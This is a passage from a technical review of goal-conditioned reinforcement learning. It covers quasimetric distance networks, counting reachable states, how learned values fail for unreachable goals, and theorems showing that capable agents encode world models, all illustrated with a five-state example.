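The table gives success rates in the giant OGBench mazes. The first four result columns come from Zheng and colleagues, and the last comes from Yamada and colleagues.

| Robot and recordings | Quasimetric RL | Myers and colleagues, 2024 | Temporal metric distillation | Multistep quasimetric estimation | Finite-time reachability |
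|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, short recordings | 49.7% | 8.1% | 9.1% | 59.2% | 81% |
| Four-legged, short recordings | 0.4% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 35.1% | 67% |
| Humanoid, short recordings | 0.4% | 0.2% | 6.3% | 26.5% | 79% |
| Humanoid, long recordings | 0.4% | 5.0% | 9.2% | 46.5% | 86% |

The results in the last column reflect more than the learned distance. Yamada and colleagues also train a policy to choose intermediate waypoints, and they give the distance network only coordinates that matter for the goal.

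Higher success doesn't necessarily mean more accurate distances. Multistep quasimetric estimation succeeds far more often than temporal metric distillation, though only the latter has a proof that it finds the optimal distances. Multistep quasimetric estimation is proved only to learn a policy at least as good as the one that produced the recordings, because its waypoints depend on what the recorded agent chose to do. When Zheng and colleagues restricted it to one-step comparisons, its success rate with the humanoid and short recordings fell from 26.5% to 0%.

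Yamada and colleagues' method uses an estimate of a reachable set during training, but only the most helpful change for each goal enters the constraint. Adding changes that lead away from the goal would enlarge the set without changing the constraint, so the method does not directly train the network to represent the set's size.

### Counting the states within k steps

Given a table of distances, we can count the states within k steps of s by counting the entries in the row for s that are at most k.

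| From | Within 0 steps | Within 1 step | Within 2 steps | Within any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| H | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A, B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These counts also determine mean reachability. If C_k(s) is the number of states within k steps of s, then

M(s) = ((1 − γ)/n) × (C₀(s) + γC₁(s) + γ²C₂(s) + …).

For S this gives 0.02 × (1 + 2.7 + 40.5) = 0.884, as before. The counts contain more information than the mean because they show how far the agent has to go before its options run out.

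Counts are sensitive to small errors near the cut-off. Wang and colleagues allowed their one-step distances to exceed the true cost by about 0.25. If every step in the example were estimated as 1.25, A and B would be 2.5 steps from S. The count within two steps would fall from 5 to 3, and the count within one step from 3 to 1. Rescaling all the distances would correct this uniform error, but not errors that differ between pairs of states.

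Larger values of k are harder still. *ChronoForest* (2026) reports that estimates of temporal distance get worse as the horizon grows. Its planner uses these estimates only to judge local progress and checks long-range connections by searching. A count of the states reachable within a few steps is therefore likely to be more reliable than a count of all reachable states, but the full count matters more for detecting a door that has locked permanently.

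### What does the triangle inequality give for free?

If the agent can get from S to H, it can get from S to everything it can reach from H. A quasimetric network has this property built in. If H is one step from S, every state within k steps of H is within k + 1 steps of S, and

M(S) ≥ γ × M(H).

When the agent can step in both directions, as between H and A, the inequality applies both ways, so mean reachability at A must be between 0.9 and 1.11 times its value at H. Mean reachability therefore can't change suddenly along a path that the agent can retrace, and it can drop sharply only at a one-way step.

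The inequality constrains the totals without a sum over goals, but computing them still requires one. For S, the inequality guarantees only that mean reachability is at least 0.9 × 0.56 = 0.504. The true value is 0.884, because the agent can also reach S and D from S, and the distances from H to other states contain no information about that.

The structure is also poor evidence of learning. *NFTR* (2026) points out that the triangle inequality holds in these networks before any training, whether or not the distances are accurate. An untrained network's totals would therefore also obey the inequality above, so a researcher who found that a trained network's totals obeyed it would need to compare the two networks.

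### What happens to infinite distances?

In quasimetric reinforcement learning, no chain of recorded moves limits the distance from H back to S, so the objective would push it up forever. Wang and colleagues' proof for networks avoids this case because its assumptions bound all optimal distances. In practice, they weaken the push as distances grow, to about half its original strength at 500 and less than 1% at 1,000. An unreachable goal therefore gets a large learned distance, but how large depends on the network and how long it trains.

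Assigning a finite distance to an unreachable state may be harmless when the agent is choosing a route, because any reachable goal will still look closer. But it can badly distort a sum of reachability over all states. With γ = 0.995, which Zheng and colleagues use in OGBench, a distance of 500 steps converts to a discounted reachability of 0.08. In a world of 1,000 states where the agent can reach only ten, the 990 unreachable states at that distance would add about 81 to the discounted sum, while the ten reachable ones would add at most 10.

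Learned distances can also have a hard limit. One method *VLD* (2025) uses to train a robot's distance estimates is a version of quasimetric learning that pushes random pairs apart only up to a maximum distance. An unreachable goal then can't be told apart from a reachable goal at that distance. If the maximum is longer than any real route, we can still count the reachable goals by treating every distance near the maximum as infinite. With 10 in place of infinity, the average distances in the five-state example are 1.2 from S, 4.4 from H, 4.6 from A and B, and 8 from D. As the maximum rises, these averages depend more on how many goals are unreachable and less on how far away the others are.

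No choice of maximum makes up for missing data. If nobody recorded a move from H to A, nothing in training directly keeps them close, even if the move is easy. A network can sometimes fill the gap by generalising from similar states. In MountainCar, a planner limited to the recorded moves scored 76 on the nine assorted states, while quasimetric reinforcement learning scored 86. But generalising could also lead a network to connect two states that look alike but are on opposite sides of a locked door.

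### Describing a goal, or a state, by its distances

Park and colleagues describe a goal by listing the distance to it from every state, and they call this list the *dual goal representation*. It is the goal's column in the table. With the states in the order S, D, H, A, B, the goal H becomes (1, ∞, 0, 1, 1).

They prove that this list contains enough information for an agent to reach the goal optimally. In a small world, for example, the only 0 in H's column is at H, so the column identifies the goal. They also prove that irrelevant noise doesn't affect the list. Two camera images of the same underlying situation have the same distances from everywhere, so they get the same list.

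A full list is impractical in a large world, so Park and colleagues train a value function that combines a state embedding and a goal embedding with a dot product. They then give the goal embedding, which serves as a compressed version of the list, to a separately trained policy. This consistently improved how well agents reached their goals across 20 OGBench tasks.

One could also describe a *state* by its distances *to* all goals, which form its row in the table. H's row is (∞, ∞, 0, 1, 1). The number of finite entries is the number of reachable states, and mean reachability is the average of γ raised to each entry. As with the successor representation, the columns give different totals. S has five finite entries in its row but only one in its column.

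If the agent could undo every step in a single step, each row would match the corresponding column, so a description of a goal would also contain the total for that state. The two descriptions differ when some steps are one-way, and those are the steps that can permanently reduce an agent's options.

Like a dot-product network, a quasimetric network can store either description and give the same outputs. Myers and colleagues use a design called a metric residual network. Its one-way part compares two embeddings number by number and takes the largest amount by which the starting state's number exceeds the goal's. (The design also has a symmetric part, which can be 0 here.)

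Suppose each embedding is the state's row, with 10 in place of infinity. H is then (10, 10, 0, 1, 1) and A is (10, 10, 1, 0, 2). The largest excess from H to A is 1, which is the right distance. The triangle inequality ensures that this works for every pair. The numbers in each embedding add up to 6 for S, 22 for H, 23 for A and B, and 40 for D. These sums rank the states as mean reachability does, with lower sums for more open states.

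Now suppose each embedding is the state's column with the signs reversed, so that H is (−1, −10, 0, −1, −1). The network outputs the same distances, but the sums are −40 for S, −31 for D, −15 for A and B, and −13 for H. These sums measure how easily the agent can get *to* each state, and S and D are close together at the low end.

Even if a state embedding contained the row, the policy might not have access to it. Park and colleagues' policy receives the learned goal embedding but only the ordinary observation of the current state. *Dual Advantage Fields* uses the state embedding to train its policy, scoring each action by how far it moves that embedding toward the goal. But each score concerns a single goal, so the method never requires summing the row.

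## How well do trained networks tell reachable goals from unreachable ones?

Any error in a value function's outputs carries over into a total computed from them. The values most at risk are the zeros, which mark unreachable goals, because common training methods supply few examples of them. Networks can learn these zeros well if training includes impossible goals. But even a small value where there should be a zero adds up over thousands of goals.

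### Why training contains few impossible goals

*GCHR* points out that moves relabelled in hindsight have positive rewards by construction, because the agent did reach the new goal. *VPFlow* (2026) trains its value function only on goals that the agent reached. If the agent reached the goal d steps later, the target is equivalent to γ^d. This is never 0 for a finite d, so the network is never trained towards 0, the value of an unreachable goal.

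In the five-state example, suppose a network gives goal A a value of 0.9 at D instead of the true value of 0, perhaps because D resembles H, which is also one step from S. This error raises D's discounted sum from 1 to 1.9, its mean reachability from 0.2 to 0.38, and its apparent number of reachable states from 1 to 2. If the network also made the same error for goals H and B, D's sum would be 3.7, above the hub's 2.8.

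The false value can also change what the agent does. When the goal is A, stepping from S to D would seem to be worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the same as stepping to H. If the false value were slightly higher, the agent would step into the dead end.

More training corrects the mistake only if it includes state D paired with goal A. When the agent stays at D with goal A, Q-learning moves the value towards 0.9 times itself. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update removes 1% of the error, so halving the error takes 69 updates. If γ is 0.99 instead of 0.9, it takes 693.

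Relabelling with later states never produces this pair, because an agent at D stays there. Relabelling with any state from the same episode adds S as a possible goal if the episode began there, but not A. The pair occurs only if the agent was pursuing A when it entered D, or if the new goal comes from another episode.

It therefore helps to keep the original goals alongside the relabelled ones, as Andrychowicz and colleagues did. Some methods discard this information because they only imitate relabelled attempts. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) identifies this as a central limitation and adds negative feedback about goals the agent failed to reach. But failure is ambiguous evidence, since an unskilled agent at H may fail to reach A too.

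Another option is to draw goals at random from all the recordings. Yang and Pajarinen explain that this pairs many states with goals that can't be reached from them, and that training on these pairs can make the policy worse. Their method more often draws goals that look reachable, which improved performance by nearly 50% on one task with a simulated hand. This makes sense for training a policy, but it removes some of the examples needed for an accurate total.

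The method trains a classifier to decide which goals look reachable, using relabelled pairs, which are known to be reachable, and random pairs, which may or may not be. Labelling every random pair unreachable would be wrong, since 15 of the 25 pairs in the five-state example are reachable. The classifier's loss corrects for this using the proportion of random pairs that are reachable, here 60%. That proportion is the average reachable count divided by the number of states, so the method needs a figure for the average count before it can classify single pairs. The classifier's only input is the learned value of each pair, so if the value of A at D is falsely high, it has no other information with which to correct the error.

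*Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning* (2025) trains a different classifier, which treats artificially generated states as unreachable unless they match the recorded data. This can keep a planner away from points inside walls. But A is a recorded state, so the classifier would classify it as reachable even when the agent is at D.

The choice of training goals can also greatly affect performance. In *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026), a planner proposes intermediate goals for the agent. When the critic trained only on goals reached later in the same trajectory, the agent learned in just one of the test environments. Training on the planner's proposals worked better.

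### Teaching a network which targets are impossible

Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, studied agents that plan using a *generator*, a network that proposes future states as targets. The agent can't reach some of these targets. A *permanently infeasible* target isn't a real state of the world, such as a picture of a game with no player in it. A *temporarily infeasible* target is a real state that the agent can't reach from its current state. A counts as temporarily infeasible from D because the agent could reach it from other states, even though an agent at D never will. A sum over a fixed list of real states only has to deal with temporarily infeasible targets.

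Their main test world is a grid with lava, a sword, a shield and a monster. The agent needs both items to defeat the monster and can't drop either, so once it picks up the sword, it can no longer reach any state in which it doesn't have it. In a second world, the agent has both items from the start, so the only unreachable targets are permanently unreachable.

Their *feasibility evaluator* estimates the probability that the agent will first reach a target after one step, two steps and so on. After a move from s to s′, training adjusts the estimate for s to match the estimate for s′ plus one step. Reaching the target counts as 0 steps, and ending the episode elsewhere counts as infinitely many. If the target is unreachable, each update makes the estimated arrival later.

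The evaluator had 16 bins in the experiments. Summing the first n bins gives the probability of reaching the goal within n steps, so one network covers every horizon up to 15 steps. The last bin combines arrivals at 16 or more steps with never arriving, so the evaluator could support a count of the states reachable within 15 steps, but not of all reachable states.

This rule works only if training includes impossible targets, so Zhao and colleagues added two relabelling strategies. *Generate* pairs a state with a target proposed by the generator. *Pertask* pairs a state with any state the agent has seen in the same task, including in other episodes. Suppose the agent picked up the shield first in an old episode and the sword first in a new one. Pairing states from the two episodes teaches the evaluator that an agent with the sword can't get to a state with only the shield. The default mixture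 took 50% of targets from the same episode, 25% from Pertask and 25% from Generate.

The study included eight sets of experiments, with 20 runs of each. In six sets, the evaluator was attached to one of three planning agents in one of the two worlds. The other two tested the evaluator alone. In the main version, agents trained for 1.5 million steps on 50 maps of 12 × 12 cells, then were tested on new maps with four densities of lava.

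The first agent, Skipper, plans through a network of candidate targets. In the sword-and-shield world, about 3% of the targets it generated were permanently infeasible and about 5% were temporarily so. Adding the evaluator significantly reduced errors in its estimated distances to both kinds. Skipper then planned through infeasible targets less often and did better on new maps. Estimates for distant reachable targets also improved, because Pertask pairs states that no single short episode connects.

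The best training mixture depended on the world and the agent. For Skipper, adding only Pertask worked best in the sword-and-shield world, and adding only Generate worked best in the simpler one. LEAP, an agent that plans a single chain of targets, failed so often in the sword-and-shield world that the researchers moved it to an 8 × 8 grid. Generate worked best there, probably because it also improved the estimates for reachable targets. A third agent, Dyna, which learns from imagined next states, improved when the evaluator rejected any imagined state with less than a 5% chance of being one step away.

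Zhao and colleagues tested the evaluator alone, letting each target cover up to five neighbouring states and collecting data from a random walk. The evaluator's errors again shrank for every kind of target.

These experiments are good evidence that a network can learn which targets are out of reach, but weaker evidence that its estimates would add up to an accurate count of reachable states. In the sword-and-shield world, about 8% of the generated targets were impossible, whereas about three quarters of all states are unreachable for an agent that holds both items. An error rate that hardly affects planning could therefore dominate a sum over every state.

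### Values in a room with no exit

*SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) uses learned values to choose where an agent should explore. It scores each candidate goal by dividing its learned value, V(s,g), by the number of earlier visits to that goal. An unreachable goal would always score 0 if the values were exact, but a tiny error in a learned value can rank it above a reachable goal. For example, a goal visited once with a false value of 0.02 scores 0.02, while a reachable goal with a value of 0.9 and 100 visits scores 0.009. The method therefore needs values for unreachable goals to be very close to zero.

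In one of their gridworlds, the agent can enter a room that it can't leave. Maps of the learned values show that tiles inside the room have almost zero value for goals outside it. A tile where the episode ends also has almost zero value for goals elsewhere. These learned values are nearly correct, and this is the closest experimental match to D's row in the five-state table.

Across this world and another with isolated rooms, SUN selected unreachable goals about one-eighth as often as a version that considered only novelty, and it selected them only early in training. Two other methods, which rely on disagreement among several value networks, selected unreachable goals much more often than SUN did.

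SUN may have benefited from how it chooses goals. Its candidate goals come from the agent's whole stored experience, including rooms that the agent can't get to in the current episode, so the agent can try them and fail. It also drops a goal if the value falls below what it was when the agent chose it, so a false value may lead to a failed attempt but not waste the whole episode.

The reward scale could also explain some of the accuracy. SUN trains with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, so a network whose outputs start near 0 would give unreachable goals roughly the right value before training. With a reward of -1 per step, the same network would start by treating every goal as already reached rather than as unreachable. Comparing the value maps before and after training would show how much the network had learned about the room.

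A network may also represent *why* a goal is impossible. *MAGELLAN* (2025) predicts the learning progress of a language-model agent in a world where some goals require objects that are missing. Its goal embeddings grouped impossible goals partly by the missing object. For example, when there was no water, the goals that involved growing things formed a cluster. However, the plot of these groups contains only impossible goals, so it doesn't show how well the embeddings separate them from possible ones.

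### Reachable goals that the agent misses

An agent can also fail to reach goals that are reachable. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, trained small value networks on an open 8 × 8 grid. Every cell is at most 14 steps from every other, so the correct count of reachable cells is 64 from any start. Given 16 steps, the trained agents succeeded for only 44% of start-goal pairs, with individual runs ranging from 26% to 67%.

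To find out why, Dash fixed one goal at a time and drew an arrow from each cell to the cell the agent would enter next. This gives a *functional graph*, in which each cell has exactly one outgoing arrow. Following the arrows eventually leads to the goal, to another cell where the agent stays put, or around a loop. Dash drew 7,760 of these graphs across five settings, which varied the grid and the training method. In 54% of the graphs, at least half the cells led to the same wrong stopping point or loop, and the average success rate was 7%. At least three quarters of the cells led to the goal in only 17% of the graphs, where the average success rate was 94%.

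A simple local check identified most failures. For each goal, Dash measured the proportion of neighbouring cells from which the agent would step into the goal. If the proportion is zero, the agent can't reach the goal from any other cell. Dash flagged goals with a proportion of one half or less, predicting a success rate below 25%. In the main setting, 92.1% of the flagged goals had success rates that low, and the check flagged 92.9% of all such goals. Passing the check doesn't guarantee success, because the agent may get stuck before it comes near the goal.

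These failures can occur without much change in a state's discounted sum. Suppose a network's values for goal A are 0.95 at A, 0.96 at B and 0.9 at H. An agent that always moves to the neighbour with the highest value will go from H to B and stay there. It never reaches A, yet H's discounted sum can be exactly 2.8. One possible cause in Dash's experiments is that episodes end when the agent reaches the goal, so no recorded move starts there and the goal's own value gets no direct training.

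Dash's agents trained for only 500 episodes, so longer training might fix many of the failures. But the results show that a count of reachable cells computed from an agent's values needs checking against its behaviour, because the count might be 64 when the agent's policy can reach fewer than half of those cells.

### Training on the reachable set directly

In *Interpretable by Design*, Zakershahrak (2025) trained networks to choose actions and answer questions about the world, with a separate module for each type of question. One module outputs a map of all the cells the agent can reach within a given number of steps. The worlds were deterministic grids with obstacles, from 8 × 8 to 32 × 32, and the training procedure computed the correct answers from the grid's rules.

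The study measured overlap by dividing the number of cells in both the predicted and true sets by the number in either.

| Training | Overlap with the true reachable set | Average return from acting |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Questions only | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.82 |

The overlap also limits how wrong a count can be. If the overlap for a state is 0.99, the predicted number of cells is within about 1% of the true number. If the overlap is 0.72, the prediction could be from 28% too low to 39% too high. But a correct count doesn't guarantee a high overlap, because from H a network could miss B, wrongly include D, and still get the right count of three.

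Removing the separate modules lowered the overlap by 0.18, more than removing any other component. But the network with an overlap of 0.99 was the worst at acting, so a network can predict the reachable set accurately without being good at reaching goals.

This is the most accurate prediction of reachability in any of these experiments, but it came from training on correct answers that an ordinary goal-conditioned agent doesn't get. The 0.72 score is more relevant to agents trained only to act, though the agents tested weren't trained on many goals. It is also hard to interpret, because on a grid with few obstacles, a guess that ignores walls and marks every cell within the step limit could overlap heavily with the true set. A comparison with that guess would show how much Zakershahrak's action-only network had learned about the layout.

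### Do deeper networks follow the maze?

Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained goal-reaching agents without demonstrations, using networks of 4 to 1,024 layers. The agents' contrastive critics took comparison goals from other trajectories. The agent didn't reach some of these goals, but nothing in the training marked which ones were impossible to reach.

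Deeper networks performed 2 to 5 times better than four-layer networks on robot-arm tasks, over 20 times better in long mazes and over 50 times better with a simulated humanoid. Performance often jumped at a particular depth, such as 8 layers in one maze and 64 in another.

The project page for *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* shows value maps from two networks in the same maze. With four layers, values were high near the start, apparently because the start is close to the goal in a straight line, though a wall separates them. With 64 layers, values were highest around the goal and fell gradually along the inside of the maze. In this maze, greater depth made the values follow the layout instead of straight-line distance to the goal.

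That is encouraging for totals, because a network that ignores walls will overestimate how much is nearby. But the maps distinguish near goals from far ones without showing which goals are unreachable. Better performance also isn't always due to better values. In one large maze, deepening the policy network helped more than deepening the critic. InfoNCE also leaves an arbitrary factor in these critics' scores, so totals might not be comparable between states even if the map follows the maze perfectly.

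### How errors add up

The experiments differ too much to rank strictly, but the source of the unreachable goals used in training seems to matter a lot. Networks did best when the training procedure supplied correct reachable sets. Adding unreachable goals on purpose also helped, and SUN's values were nearly right in a small world where the agent could repeatedly try goals and fail. There is much less reason to trust the zeros of a network trained only on goals the agent reached.

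Small false values can add up to most of a total and hide how much states differ, as can the finite distances that stand in for infinite ones. Suppose there are 10,000 goals and the agent can reach 100 of them, with an average value of 0.5. The true discounted sum is 50. If the network gives each unreachable goal a value of 0.01 instead of 0, those goals add 99 and the sum becomes 149. A dead end from which the agent can reach only its current state should have a sum of 1, but would have about 101. The first state's sum should be 50 times the dead end's, but would be only about 1.5 times as large.

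Averaging over many goals doesn't remove this error. The network's estimate for a reachable goal can be too high or too low, so some of those errors cancel. An unreachable goal's true value is 0, so if the network's outputs are always between 0 and 1, any error is an overestimate.

The order of the states is more robust than their totals. In the five-state example, if every unreachable goal had the same false value, D would overtake H only if that value were above 0.9, because H's sum would rise too. If the errors occurred only at D, an average false value of 0.45 would be enough. Such uneven errors are a risk because an agent that rarely enters a dead end will have few failures there to learn from.

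An experimenter could instead count the goals whose values exceed some threshold. A threshold of 0.1 would remove false values of 0.01, but with γ = 0.9 it would also remove every goal more than 21 steps away.

Small error rates can also cause large errors in the count when most goals are unreachable. With the same 10,000 goals, suppose the network misses 5% of the reachable ones and wrongly accepts 1% of the rest. It classifies about 99% of goals correctly, but it counts 95 reachable goals and 99 unreachable ones, for a total of 194, almost twice the true count of 100.

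An experimenter who knows both error rates can correct the count. Subtracting 1% of all 10,000 goals from 194 leaves 94, and dividing by 0.94 (1 minus the two error rates) gives the true count, 100. But this works only if the rates hold for the state being tested. Rates measured in open areas may be badly wrong for a dead end, so the experimenter would need to measure them there too.

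## Does skill at many goals force an agent to learn what is reachable?

An agent that succeeds often enough at certain goals must have learned how its world works, whatever its architecture or training. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this by showing how to reconstruct a world's transition probabilities from an agent's choices alone. With those probabilities, we can work out which states the agent can reach. But the proof assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other, so it doesn't cover worlds with dead ends or locked doors, where the number of reachable states is worth knowing.

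### What counts as skill?

Richens and colleagues build goals out of sub-goals. Each sub-goal specifies some states or actions and whether they must occur now, at the next step or eventually. A *sequential goal* is a list of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, and its *depth* is the length of the list. A *composite goal* is a set of sequential goals, any one of which is enough for the agent to succeed. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can deal with a faulty machine either by carrying out a series of repairs or by finding an engineer.

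A *bounded goal-conditioned agent* satisfies

P(the agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent achieves ψ)

for every composite goal ψ of depth n or less. The *failure rate* δ is relative to what is possible. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must achieve it at least 60% of the time. If the goal is impossible, both sides are 0 and the agent can do anything.

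The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state and follows a policy with no randomness, and that the world has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities.

### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose we add moves from D and H back to S in the five-state example, so that the agent can reach every state from every other. S also has a button that takes the agent to A with probability 0.1 and to D otherwise. An experimenter can estimate this probability from the agent's choices, without seeing what the button does.

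The experimenter offers the agent a composite goal with two options. Both require it to press the button ten times, returning to S after each press. The first option succeeds if at most k presses lead to A, and the second succeeds if more than k do. The agent has to commit to an option with its first action, for example by staying at S for the first or stepping to H for the second.

The agent can always get back to S and has no deadline, so a perfect agent will complete all ten presses. After that, only luck decides whether it succeeds, and the binomial distribution gives the chances:

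| k | At most k presses lead to A | More than k presses lead to A | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Second |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.26 | First |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.07 | First |

A perfect agent chooses the second option when k is 0 and switches to the first when k is 1. Dividing k at the switch by the number of presses gives an estimate of 0.1. This matches the true probability partly by luck, since any probability between about 0.07 and 0.16 would produce the same switch.

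An imperfect agent can choose the worse option only if it isn't much worse. When k is 0, the worse option's chance of success is 46% lower than the better one's, and when k is 1 it is 64% lower. So any agent with δ below 0.46 switches at the same point as a perfect agent. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state gives a model of the whole world.

### How accurate is the recovered model?

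If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Ten presses require a depth of 21, with one sub-goal for the first action and two for each press. At this depth, a perfect agent gives an error of at most 0.095 for the button. With 100 presses, the bound falls to 0.03, or to 0.042 if δ is 0.5. For any δ below 1, the bound approaches 0 as n grows. Even an agent that often fails can therefore reveal an accurate model if its failure rate stays the same on much deeper goals.

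That condition is demanding, because small flaws compound over long goals. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an imperfect agent's choices depend only on the current state and the goal, no fixed limit below 1 on its failure rate holds at every goal depth. The paper instead certifies single transitions on which the agent does well. In a maze of 625 states, the agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at certified transitions, but often got stuck in loops when a different pair of objects was at uncertified ones. Certification checks the agent's knowledge of a transition against its true probability, which must already be known or well estimated.

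The goals in the proof are also unusual and numerous. Few designers would train a robot to press a button ten times and get a particular result at most once. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so testing each with 100 attempts takes about 200,000 composite goals. An agent could be good at thousands of ordinary goals without meeting the theorem's conditions.

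### Does the method work in practice?

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version in a randomly generated world of 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. The agents trained on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. After 10,000 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 with goals of depth up to 10, 0.034 with depth up to 50, and 0.031 with depth up to 600. After only 500 steps, the error was still 0.155 with depth up to 600, because testing an agent on deeper goals can't reveal what it hasn't learned.

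Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The error still fell roughly as n^−1/2, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed within 4%. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) later proved a version of the theorem that needs only a low average failure rate and bounds only the average error. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) also replaces the worst-case condition with an average over tasks and recovers a model of part of the world.

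The size of the errors is hard to judge. If the average covers every combination of state, action and next state, as the paper describes, estimating every probability as 0 would give an average error of 0.05, because the 20 probabilities for each action add up to 1. An error of 0.031 would then be only 38% lower.

A more important limitation is that these agents already had a model, because they estimated transition probabilities from experience and used them to plan. The recovery method had access only to the agents' choices, so the experiment is good evidence that the method can extract an existing model, but it doesn't show that agents without an explicit model learn one.

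### Random agents and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose randomly and agents that can't see the full state.

For agents that choose randomly, the proof works only if δ is below 1/2. An agent that tossed a coin between the two options would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, but the experimenter would learn nothing from its choices. When δ is below 1/2, the experimenter looks for the value of k at which the agent starts to favour the first option, and the error again shrinks as n^−1/2.

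The result for hidden states is more surprising because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that a perfect agent can achieve these goals by moving at random after its first action. In a finite world where every state is reachable from every other, random movement will eventually bring the agent back to S to press the button again, so only the first choice requires knowledge. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can succeed without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it might not need to know the transition probabilities at all.

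Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. For the button, the experimenter can ask the agent to choose between one press that leads to A and a run of presses that all lead to D. A perfect agent prefers a run of 21 presses, which has a 0.109 chance of all leading to D, but not a run of 22, which has a 0.098 chance. From this switch, the experimenter can infer that the probability of reaching A is between about 0.0996 and 0.1027.

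The extension still assumes that in every world in the paper, every state is reachable from every other. The argument about random movement depends on this assumption.

### Which goals don't require a model?

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent doesn't need a model if it has only one-step goals, which must be met immediately after its first action. If all the actions in a state had the same effects, every choice would be optimal, whatever the probabilities of those effects. So the agent's optimal choices can't rule out any value for a given probability.

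Neither theorem settles what ordinary goal-conditioned agents must learn. A goal such as "eventually reach A" has depth 1, where the main theorem gives no useful limit, and it isn't a one-step goal, so the other theorem doesn't cover it. Cifuentes's argument about random movement does apply here. If every state is reachable from every other, an agent that moves at random will eventually reach any single state with probability 1. By the theorem's standard it is perfect at all these goals, though it has learned nothing. Discounting penalises delay, so an agent trained to maximize discounted reward does need to learn something about which way to go.

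An agent needs to learn only a limited amount about its world to pursue one goal. The post *how much information does an optimal policy contain about* considers agents that maximize a single reward function, and shows that each policy is optimal in an equal share of all possible worlds. With 20 states and 5 actions there are 5^20 policies, so learning which one is optimal gives about 46 bits of information about the world. A full model of the same world has 1,900 separate probabilities, each with infinitely many possible values.

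### From a model to a count

Given an accurate model, finding a reachable set is easy. We start with the current state, add every state one action can lead to, and repeat from the new states until no more appear. Every reachable set is therefore computable from the agent's policy, in the sense used in the first section.

But in the worlds the theorem covers, this search always ends with every state. Only counts within a limited number of steps can differ. With the added moves from D and H back to S, and without the button, the five-state example has these counts:

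| From | Within 1 step | Within 2 steps | Within 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| H | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| A, B | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 5 |

D is no longer a dead end, and an agent there only needs more time. The theorem therefore covers knowledge of how quickly an agent's options become available, but not of whether it has lost them permanently.

Rare transitions can also distort the counts. With 100 attempts per transition, a perfect agent's choices give an estimate of 0 for any probability below about 0.7%. If the only way into a room is a door that opens on 0.5% of tries, the recovered model will leave out the whole room, although an agent that kept trying would eventually get in.

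The estimate used in the proof never treats an impossible transition as possible. When a transition is impossible, "more than 0 successes" is impossible too, so any agent with δ below 1 must choose "at most 0", and the estimate is exactly 0. A count from such a model can be too low but never too high, unlike a total taken from a value function that gives unreachable goals small positive values. But with 600 repetitions, the simplified method in the experiment would give an impossible transition a probability of about 0.0045, so a count based on it would need a cut-off.

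Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else. They also make no claim about what the agent knows in a deeper sense. The model could be spread through the network in any form, as long as the agent makes the right choices. The number of reachable states is even further from what the theorem proves, because to find it the experimenter has to query the agent about every transition, assemble the answers into a model and then search that model.

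### What happens at a one-way step?

In the original five-state example, pressing the button at S takes the agent to A or D, and it can never return to S. Any goal that requires ten presses is therefore impossible, so the agent can choose either option and we learn nothing from its choice. In the main theorem, Nayebi keeps the assumption that every state can be reached from every other, to rule out worlds with permanently isolated regions. This excludes many worlds, including those where a vase can break or a Sokoban box can get stuck in a corner.

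The method still works within each part of the world that the agent can't leave. H, A and B are all reachable from one another, so the experimenter can question an agent at H to learn every transition among them and see that none leads to S or D. If the agent is skilled enough when it starts at H, the experimenter can compute the correct count of 3 there, and likewise 1 at D. But the experimenter can't compute the count of 5 at S, which is needed to see what the agent gives up by leaving S.

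There are other ways to query the agent about S. For example, Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* assumes that episodes restart, so an experimenter can recreate the same situation and query the agent again. A restart could return the agent to S for another press.

Nayebi's results for hidden states don't require the agent to return. The agent bets on whether a fixed sequence of actions will produce a given result, and the bet doesn't affect the world. By offering the same bet against lotteries with different odds, an experimenter can work out the probability the agent's choices imply. At S, such bets could establish that going to H and then A ends at A, and that no sequence starting with D ends there. The experimenter could then count the states within a few steps, even when some steps are one-way. However, these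 agents have to be good at predicting, so it is less surprising that they have a predictive model. The guarantee is also an average over situations, so an agent could still be wrong about dead ends it rarely visits.

### Recovering transitions from values

The agents in earlier sections learn values, which contain more information than their choices do. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (*Inverting the Bellman Equation*, 2026) recover a model from those values, and their definition of the world allows one-way steps.

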